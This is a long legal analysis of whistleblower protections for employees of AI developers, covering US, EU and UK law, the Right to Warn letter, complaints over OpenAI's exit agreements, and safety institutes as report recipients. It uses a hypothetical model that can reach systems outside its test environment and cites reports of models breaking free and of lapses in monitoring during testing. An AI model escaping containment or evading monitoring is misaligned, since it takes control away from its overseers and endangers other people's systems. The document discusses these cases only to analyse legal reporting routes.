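Federal law protects some reports to legislators, but the rules differ by the report's subject and form. Sarbanes-Oxley covers information given to any member or committee of Congress about fraud or securities violations. The nuclear whistleblower law expressly covers testimony before Congress, but it does not expressly cover a private letter to one member. Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC, so telling only a senator is not enough.

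Federal employees have had a general right since 1912 to give information to Congress or one of its members, but private employees have no equivalent. An engineer at an AI developer who tells a member of Congress about a dangerous but lawful model has no federal protection against retaliation. If the developer were a public company, federal law could protect the same engineer for reporting misleading financial accounts to that member.

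Criminal law does little to fill the gap. Sarbanes-Oxley added 18 U.S.C. § 1513(e), which makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the section would not cover a report to Congress. Company promises may also leave out Congress. OpenAI had said it did not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but Wilson and colleagues (2025) noted that the statement did not appear to extend to Congress. They also doubted that a promise not to prohibit disclosures included a promise not to punish them.

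Legislators need these reports because companies may leave important facts out of their answers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, said executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI about its security, and the lawmakers complained that the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings. Congress therefore learned of at least the executives' response from the press rather than from the company's reply.

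The letter asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Individual members can ask such questions but cannot compel a company to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, so it has more power to check an employee's claim. Neither a committee nor an individual member can order a developer to switch off a model.

The letter was mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after it checked their personal phones and saw that their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal were set to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A company spokesperson said the three had handled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says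 mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), while the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust".

The two sides disagree about what the researchers disclosed, but their choice of recipient would be a problem on either account. An outside safety researcher may understand the technical evidence better than any member of Congress, but neither the Sarbanes-Oxley list of recipients nor California's general whistleblower statute includes outside safety researchers. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI actually punished them for reporting a legal violation internally, or because it expected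 them to go to a government agency.

### One legislator in California

Suppose another of the engineer's colleagues finds evidence that the company has broken the law and sends it to a single member of the California State Assembly. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would cover the subject of the report, but it is unclear whether one legislator is a recipient the section covers. It protects disclosures to a "government or law enforcement agency" and information given to a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", but it defines neither phrase. The same question would arise if the colleague wrote to a member of Congress.

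A legislator is a government official, but in ordinary English one person is hardly an agency. The US Supreme Court read a different statute in a similar way in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), when it held that a federal court was not a government "department or agency". It overruled an earlier case that had interpreted "department" broadly enough to include the legislature. California courts do not have to follow *Hubbard* when they interpret the state's Labor Code, though the employer would surely cite it.

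The colleague could answer that a court should read section 1102.5 generously because it exists to bring violations to light. California's Public Records Act offers another argument. It excludes the legislature from its definition of "state agency", but the wording of that exclusion treats legislative bodies as a kind of agency. If "agency" could never include them, the exclusion would hardly be necessary. This might help with a report to the Assembly as an institution, but it doesn't make an individual member an agency. New York's law avoids the dispute by expressly including individual legislators and their staff.

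The words "public body" fit a legislative committee much better than a single legislator. A committee that holds a hearing on AI safety is conducting an inquiry, so an employee who testifies there about a suspected violation should be protected. A legislator who reads an employee's letter is not obviously conducting an inquiry on behalf of a public body. If a committee then opens an inquiry because of the letter, the employee could be protected for testifying but not for writing the letter.

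The colleague can reduce this risk by sending the same evidence to the California Attorney General, whose office is clearly a government agency, before or at the same time as writing to the legislator. The company could still claim it objected only to the letter, but it would have to explain why it tolerated one report and punished an identical one. None of this helps the engineer, who has no violation to report even to a full committee.

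### Trade secrets and the meaning of "in confidence"

An employee who brings evidence may face a lawsuit as well as dismissal. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces the risk of a lawsuit through an immunity in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). The text, which LawAI quotes, covers a disclosure made "in confidence" to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local "government official". The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A separate provision covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

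The immunity protects employees, contractors and consultants from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The provision doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. Employers must give notice of the immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to do so can still sue an employee for disclosing a trade secret, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee.

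A single legislator is better described as a "government official" than as a "government agency". A California employee who confidentially shows an assembly member proof of a violation may therefore be safe from a trade-secret suit but have no clear protection against dismissal. The employee should also agree on confidentiality with the legislator before sharing anything, because members of Congress can publish what they receive. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected Gravel for what he did there, but it does not protect a legislator's source.

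Disclosure to a journalist fails the test. Reporters are neither officials nor, in that role, attorneys, and they usually want information in order to publish it, not to keep it in confidence. A source might argue that an article would reach officials "indirectly", much as the Boeing auditors argued that theirs would cause information to reach Congress. Even if a court accepted that, the article would also inform competitors and the public, so reporting a violation could hardly have been the sole purpose. Wilson and colleagues conclude that giving trade secrets to the media or the public remains illegal.

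Whether trade secret immunity covers a disclosure depends partly on who receives it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. If the documents contained trade secrets, the immunity could cover giving them to officials in confidence to report violations, but not giving them to the newspaper.

The condition about a suspected violation excludes even a confidential disclosure by the AI engineer to a senator, unless a lawyer can identify a law that the company may have broken. The engineer can still describe the danger without revealing trade secrets, but that makes the warning harder to check.

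### Public disclosure in European law

European laws treat the press as a later step, available once other recipients have failed or when the danger is too serious to wait. Under Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, a person who makes a public disclosure qualifies for protection in any of these situations:

- They reported to a competent authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
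- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or would have a low prospect of success because of the particular circumstances.

The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in duly justified cases. The first of these routes requires that the authority has also had a chance to act, so an internal report that led to no action is not enough. The directive's examples of a low prospect of success include cases where someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or where an authority colludes with the wrongdoer.

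If the engineer worked in the developer's Paris office, they would first have to identify a breach of EU law. The directive is somewhat broader than California's section 1102.5 because it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, and breaches that have not happened but very likely will. The areas it covers include the security of network and information systems, and the EU's AI Act extends it to infringements of that act. A model that can reach other computers might fall within one of these areas, but a danger that neither breaches an EU rule nor defeats its purpose would not.

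If there was a breach, the engineer could report it to an authority, wait for the deadline and then go to the press. Going straight to a newspaper would be riskier. The engineer could argue that a model able to copy itself elsewhere creates a risk of irreversible damage, but the present evidence shows only that it can reach other systems. The engineer could also argue that an authority without power over the model might offer a "low prospect" of an effective response. That argument has some force, but the directive's examples concern concealment and collusion, and a company would say that a lack of legal power is different.

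The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 would help the engineer more at the outset, because it does not require a violation of law. A worker can report information that they reasonably believe shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, as long as they also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Under section 43G, a worker who takes this information to the press must reasonably believe that it is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the worker must meet one further condition:

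- They reasonably believe that the employer will penalise them if they report to it or to a prescribed person, meaning a regulator or other official that the government has listed for the subject.
- There is no prescribed person for the subject, and they reasonably believe that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if they report to it.
- They have already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

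The second of these conditions expressly covers cases where there is no regulator, but the worker must also expect the employer to hide the evidence. An engineer in London would find it easier to meet the third condition by telling a manager first. Section 43G sets no waiting period after that, but an employment tribunal would consider what the company had done about the warning or could reasonably have been expected to do. It would also weigh how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing, and who received the information. A careful conversation with a specialist journalist would be easier to defend than a post on X that included the network layout.

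Section 43H drops the further condition when the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker need not have told anyone else first, but the other requirements remain. The tribunal decides for itself whether the problem was exceptionally serious, so the worker's sincere belief that it was is not enough. The engineer's evidence of a model that can reach other systems might not qualify without a credible account of the harm it could do there. Evidence that the model had already entered a hospital's network would make a much stronger case.

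UK law also treats members of Parliament as prescribed persons, but only for subjects that the list also assigns to someone else. If a worker's concern falls outside every regulator's subject, an MP may not be a prescribed person for it either, and the worker would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented for US law to let employees disclose information directly to the public. This fairly describes the position at most private companies, but the asbestos law for schools and the statute that protected MacLean are exceptions.

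### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two employees of frontier developers went public in 2026 as they left their jobs. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X in September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his claim that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He argued that their safety work could not withstand the competitive pressure, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers saw the hazards but continued because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

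David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years in which he wrote the safety reports behind 12 launches. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). A week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

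Anti-retaliation law could have done very little to protect either of them for these statements. Both resigned, but a typical claim begins with a dismissal or some other punishment. A resignation can count as a dismissal if the employer made conditions intolerable, but their public criticisms were about how the companies develop AI. They also spoke to the public, and neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor section 1102.5 covers reports to the public. Both described a general lack of care without alleging the specific violation that most of these laws require.

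Coxon could have sent the same post to a member of Congress, but no federal law would have protected a general warning about the race to superintelligence. Robinson argued that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant, but no federal body has a role at OpenAI comparable to the NRC's at nuclear plants. A nuclear worker who thinks a plant's culture is unsafe can go to the NRC, which published a policy statement on safety culture in 2011, though a retaliation claim still depends on a more specific safety concern.

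The law could matter more to former employees if a company acted against them after they left. Some statutes, including New York's, protect them, which may help if an employer withholds money it owes them or tries to keep them out of other jobs. That protection still depends on what they reported and to whom. A contract can also restrict former employees long after they leave. According to Transformer, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. She still testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025.

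Resigning gave Coxon and Robinson more freedom to speak, but it ended their access to the systems they were worried about. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A post on X is not a report to any recipient named in Sarbanes-Oxley or section 1102.5, so Hubinger depended largely on Anthropic's willingness to let him say this and stay.

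## 2024: AI employees ask for a recipient and try existing agencies

Two years before Coxon and Robinson spoke out, a group of AI employees asked their companies to decide in advance who could receive a warning. OpenAI's exit paperwork prompted the request. In May 2024 news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even by citing public facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

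### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

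The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising these concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
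- It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take these concerns to the same three recipients or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they would remain free to go public. The EU directive also treats public disclosure as a later step, but it sets deadlines for the authority's response. The letter set no deadlines and did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate.

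It also left some doubt about whether employees could publish trade secrets. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines confidential information as anything non-public about the company, which includes trade secrets as well as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. If the other signatories used the term the same way, the last principle could protect an employee who published a trade secret after every other process had failed. The signatories did agree that a report should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

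The signatories wanted these promises because ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Bullock and Arnold use the file-sharing service Napster to show how law can lag behind technology. When Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether it was legal. By the time the courts settled that, new sites were using slightly different technology, and lower courts found some of them lawful until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005. An employee who had to name a violation would have struggled throughout that period. Congress had already removed the need to name a violation for federal employees and for railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

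The signatories' lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, told The New York Times that employees are "an important line of safety defense". But their warnings need a recipient who can act on them, and each type of recipient listed in the letter had limits. The letter listed regulators, but the signatories also complained that AI companies faced no effective government oversight, so the term partly referred to a body that did not exist. A board could stop a project, but it is part of the company. An independent organisation could have the expertise to check a claim but would have no power to order a company to act, and the letter did not name one. A later proposal for an AI safety hotline was an attempt to fill this gap.

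OpenAI's current policy meets some of the letter's requests. The company opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the letter, and published a revised whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. An OpenAI engineer with evidence that a model could leave its test environment could therefore report it without identifying a broken law.

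OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and certain issues may go to the board's audit committee. In its announcement, the company also confirms that employees may report to government agencies, and it names the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the SEC and the California Attorney General. None of these agencies specialises in testing AI models. Confidentiality agreements still forbid employees to reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, so an employee who wants to hand over technical evidence has to work out what the law protects.

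### The complaint to the SEC

That summer, OpenAI insiders took the exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had clear authority over at least some of their terms. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024, asking the agency to act on a complaint they had already filed. The lawyers said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. They also alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial awards Congress created for whistleblowers.

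The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. Under the rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication breaks the rule. Unlike an anti-retaliation claim, a case under this rule does not require that the company has punished an employee.

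The SEC had already used the rule against a private company. In September 2023, the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, an energy and technology firm in Nebraska whose separation agreements had required certain departing employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC therefore did not see OpenAI's private ownership as an obstacle, although a commentator in the National Law Review has questioned whether the agency's jurisdiction extends to any "person". Because Monolith settled, no court ruled on that question in its case.

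The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities, however broadly the word "person" is read. If the complaint had succeeded completely, the SEC could have fined OpenAI, ordered it to stop using the terms and required it to tell former employees that they were free to talk to the agency. It could not have examined whether OpenAI's models were safe unless the company had misled investors about them. Employees could have reported to the SEC more safely, but the agency would have had no authority to act on most of their concerns.

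A successful complaint might still have helped them indirectly. A company that has to rewrite a blanket ban on talking to federal authorities will probably remove it for every agency, because allowing reports only to the SEC would look bad. In OpenAI's public reply, reported in the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), a spokesperson said the company's policy protected reports to any national, federal, state or local agency, and that OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also voided its right to cancel vested equity and had never used that right.

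On 1 August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. His staff had already requested records twice in July, and his spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet provided them.

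The SEC does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint, but it may have investigated, since it can open and close an inquiry without telling the public. OpenAI had already changed its terms in May, after press coverage and before the July letter. Bullock and Arnold point out that the company's promise did not change the law, so another developer could propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep an employee quiet.

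### The Federal Trade Commission

An employee whose concern doesn't involve investors might go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. For a deception case, the employee would have to identify a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, the standard described in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, sue the company and seek an order governing its future conduct.

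The FTC has examined safety claims before. In 2023 it asked OpenAI for its public statements about what its products could do and for everything it had told people about their limitations and risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC lawsuits since April 2025 over deceptive AI marketing, including one against Growth Cave for misrepresenting its "AI software" to consumers. A frontier developer that conceals a dangerous capability would be a different problem for the FTC, because its product would do more than customers knew.

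The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security. An unfairness claim might suit the engineer better than a deception claim if the model could reach computers that hold customers' data.

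The FTC became a much more serious recipient in autumn 2026. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, an investigation it had opened that summer (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026)). Two weeks later, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had issued subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to the summary of Curi's source in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The source also said the FTC planned to make senior executives testify.

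While those demands are outstanding, an employee who knows of an undisclosed incident can tell FTC staff which documents to look for. The FTC Act has no anti-retaliation provision, but in California, section 1102.5 would cover the report if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that it disclosed a violation of the act. The investigation reportedly concerns consumer protection, which doesn't clearly cover a model's danger to people who never bought anything from the company.

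### Workplace safety, export controls and state attorneys general

OSHA and its California counterpart take complaints about hazards to workers. Federal law requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. Inspectors can enter the premises, issue citations, propose fines and require the employer to remove the hazard. Federal law also forbids retaliation against an employee who complains, but the employee has only 30 days to file a claim. The engineer would have to explain how the model could physically hurt somebody at work, which might be possible at a developer whose models control robots or laboratory equipment. A model that can reach other people's computers endangers outsiders, whom OSHA does not protect.

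The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, so a report to it would have to allege that the company sent controlled hardware, software or technical information abroad, or shared it with a foreign national, without a required licence. The bureau can investigate, impose fines and take away a company's export privileges, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations. An employee who saw a colleague send controlled chip designs to a foreign company would have a strong report. The engineer would need evidence that something controlled had left the country. Even a model that copied its own weights to a server overseas might not qualify, because a licence requirement would have to cover those weights. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced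 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

State attorneys general enforce consumer law and supervise charities, which has given those of Delaware and California unusual influence over OpenAI because its parent organisation was a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year reviewing the company's plan to restructure, which at first would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial business. She issued a statement of no objection in October 2025 and said the state had secured structural reform and action on safety, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

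An OpenAI employee could have told either office that the plan would weaken the charity's safety mission, and the state could have asked for changes or gone to court. The states had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity. At a developer that has always been an ordinary business, an employee would need to allege deception or another breach of state law. The attorney general could then subpoena documents, and could sue if the company had broken the law.

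### The federal contractor statute

The remaining substitute is a statute that protects employees of companies that do business with the federal government. It does not require a violation of law. Section 4712 of title 41, in the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts*, covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. They may report gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a legal violation connected with a federal contract or grant. They may also report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", the standard that protects federal employees. The law protects a report made to any of these recipients:

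- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract or grant at the relevant agency
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- someone at the contractor who has responsibility for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

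Federal law generally does not protect a warning to Congress about a danger that breaks no law, but this list makes an exception for employees of AI developers that have federal contracts. Bommasani and colleagues also note that public-sector protections may sometimes apply to private employees when the government buys AI from their company.

It is less clear whether the danger must relate to the contract. The statute expressly ties every other category to federal contracts, grants or funds, but the danger clause has no such words. The courts in *Digital Realty* and *MacLean* both gave weight to such differences in wording, and an employee could argue that any substantial and specific danger at a contractor qualifies. The company could answer that the statute is about public contracts and sends retaliation complaints to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", which implies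 that an agency must be involved in some way. The employee has the better argument from the text, but would need to ask a lawyer how courts have read the clause before relying on it.

The remedies are good. An employee has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The agency head can then order the contractor to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the agency denies relief, or generally if it hasn't issued an order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights, so a confidentiality clause like the ones in OpenAI's old exit papers could not remove them.

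The statute does not protect an intelligence contractor's employee if the report concerns an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to such an agency. It also creates no new right to disclose classified information. A separate statute covers Defense Department contractors.

### Two routes for the engineer

Suppose the engineer's company has publicly stated that its most capable models run only in isolated environments and cannot reach outside systems until they pass safety tests. The engineer knows that the new model has not passed and can reach other systems. The statement looks false, so the engineer could report it to the FTC.

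The report would now be about the statement, and the engineer would have to show when the company published it, who was likely to rely on it, what the tests found and, ideally, that executives had seen the results. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but evidence that it knew the statement was false would make the case more persuasive. The hardest part would be showing that the statement mattered to consumers, since no customer has access to this model. The engineer could argue that people choose the company's existing products because they trust its safety practices, and the company would reply that the statement had nothing to do with those products.

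Misled investors might be easier to find. Even a private company must not lie to people who buy its shares, and an investor could well care that the developer's model can break into other companies' systems. The engineer could tell the SEC, as Dodd-Frank requires for protection from retaliation, and Rule 21F-17 would bar the company from using a confidentiality agreement to block the report. Alleging a violation of law would also bring the engineer closer to qualifying for the trade-secret immunity that covers confidential reports to officials.

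A complaint to the FTC or the SEC would leave out much of the warning. The engineer wants somebody to restrict the model this week, while the agency would ask whether the company had misled people. The company could withdraw or qualify the statement, settle with the agency and keep using the model. This route also depends on the company having said something false, so a developer that promised nothing about its test environments would be harder to report than one that broke a promise.

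If there was no false statement, but the company sells a chatbot service to the Department of Transportation, the engineer could still warn the department's inspector general about danger to the public. The engineer does not work on that contract, but section 4712 covers a contractor's employees whether or not they do. Showing that the danger was "substantial and specific" would take the same kind of evidence as under New York's section 740.

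The company might still argue that the danger had no connection with the contract. In response, the engineer could look for a link, such as a route from the model to servers that hold the department's data. A regulation that requires contractors to protect such data would also give the engineer a legal violation to report. A breach of contract alone might not be enough, because the statute refers to a violation of "law, rule, or regulation".

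This route preserves more of the warning, since the engineer can say openly that the model is dangerous. But the recipients' powers extend only to the contract. The inspector general can investigate and subpoena documents, and the officials who manage the contract can demand answers, withhold further work or end the agreement. Pressure from a large customer might be enough to make the company restrict the model. But the company could instead satisfy the officials by separating the department's data from the model, and keep using the model everywhere else, leaving others exposed.

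### How much existing law already covers

Existing law may offer more protection than the engineer's difficulties suggest. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a guide from a group that supports AI insiders, calls it a common misconception that employees have no protection unless a law covers their particular AI risk. A company that fails to adopt reasonable safeguards, especially when it knows how people misuse its models, could be liable under older computer crime laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 502 of California's Penal Code. An employee in California who reports such a violation can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. AIWI also suggests that the SEC's programme may cover restrictive agreements and significant differences between what a company says publicly and what it knows internally.

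This reply is right that some employees who think they have only a safety concern may, with a lawyer's help, find that they have a legal one too, since reasonable cause is enough under section 1102.5. The engineer should ask who owns the systems the model can reach, because computer-crime law becomes relevant if they belong to another company. These laws generally punish people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission, and the developer would say it never intended its model to break in anywhere. That defence gets weaker if managers keep running the model after a clear written warning, so an internal report could help create the legal violation that the engineer later takes to an agency.

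But the argument works best after something has gone wrong. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that learns its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. They think an enterprising prosecutor might succeed with charges after a disaster, but that before one it is highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. They also doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse. Their example even includes a false statement, which the engineer's original case lacks. Sayidali and colleagues similarly find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger before the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body.

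Before taking the risk, insiders can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to put questions to technical and legal experts without revealing confidential information. The service is close to the independent organisation that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. It could help the engineer decide whether the behaviour is as dangerous as it seems and which agency might be interested. But the experts cannot check the logs, because the service asks employees not to share them.

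## AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office as recipients, 2023 to 2026

Government testers could examine the kind of logs that AIWI's experts ask employees not to share. The United Kingdom and the United States have each had an institute for testing advanced models since 2023, and the European Commission has had an AI Office since 2024. The two institutes know a great deal about models but depend on companies for access. The AI Office can demand access, and it appears to be the only one of the three with a dedicated whistleblower channel.

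### What the UK and US institutes can do

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute's job was to test advanced models, research their safety and share its findings with other governments, companies and academics. The government said from the start that the institute would not be a regulator. In the same week, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and has almost no regulatory authority. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

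Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and described it as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. These changes affected the institutes' priorities more than their powers, because both had always tested models by agreement with the companies.

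If an engineer told CAISI that a model could leave its test environment, CAISI could ask the developer for access but could not order it to stop using the model. The developer could refuse access, though it might well agree, since it has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. CAISI could also pass the warning to an agency with legal power over the problem, if it could find one.

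Legislation might not change this. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft from June, would write a similar center into law. It provides for voluntary testing agreements but expressly denies the center any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.

### The voluntary reviews of June 2026

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release. The reviews cannot block a release, but an insider could make them much more useful by telling the reviewers which test to repeat or which result the company left out. However, the engineer's company may have no release date from which to count the 30 days.

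Employees may also struggle to find out what their company has promised. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Breaking a voluntary promise is usually not illegal, so even an employee who knew the terms might have nothing to report under California's section 1102.5.

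Lying to the reviewers could be a crime even if the company was free to tell them nothing. 18 U.S.C. § 1001 prohibits knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction. If the company told the reviewers that the model had never left its test environment, after executives had read the engineer's logs showing that it had, the engineer would have a suspected federal crime to report, and section 1102.5 would cover a report of it to any government agency. If the company only kept the model out of the review, the engineer would not have this crime to report.

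### Reporting to CAISI

Neither institute appears to advertise a channel for individual whistleblowers. When the EU's tool opened in November 2025, AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel, which implies that neither institute had one by then. The House committee's draft lists many duties for the proposed center, including testing models and comparing American and foreign AI, but does not include receiving employees' reports.

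An employee can email a CAISI scientist, but without a formal channel there is no deadline for a reply and no procedure that keeps the employee's name from the developer. A scientist who works with the developer every week might naturally ask the developer about the employee's concern.

Whether the email is protected depends on how each statute describes the recipients it covers. No court appears to have ruled on CAISI's status under any of these laws, so the table separates what their wording settles from what remains open.

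| Law | Recipient | What the text settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York section 740 | A "public body", including any federal public agency or its offices | CAISI qualifies | Very little |
| California section 1102.5 | A "government or law enforcement agency" | The agency can be federal and needs no power over the matter | Whether an office inside NIST is itself an "agency", though a report to it also reaches NIST |
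| California section 1107.1 | "A federal authority", among others | The body need not be a law enforcement agency | Whether a body without power over developers is an "authority" |
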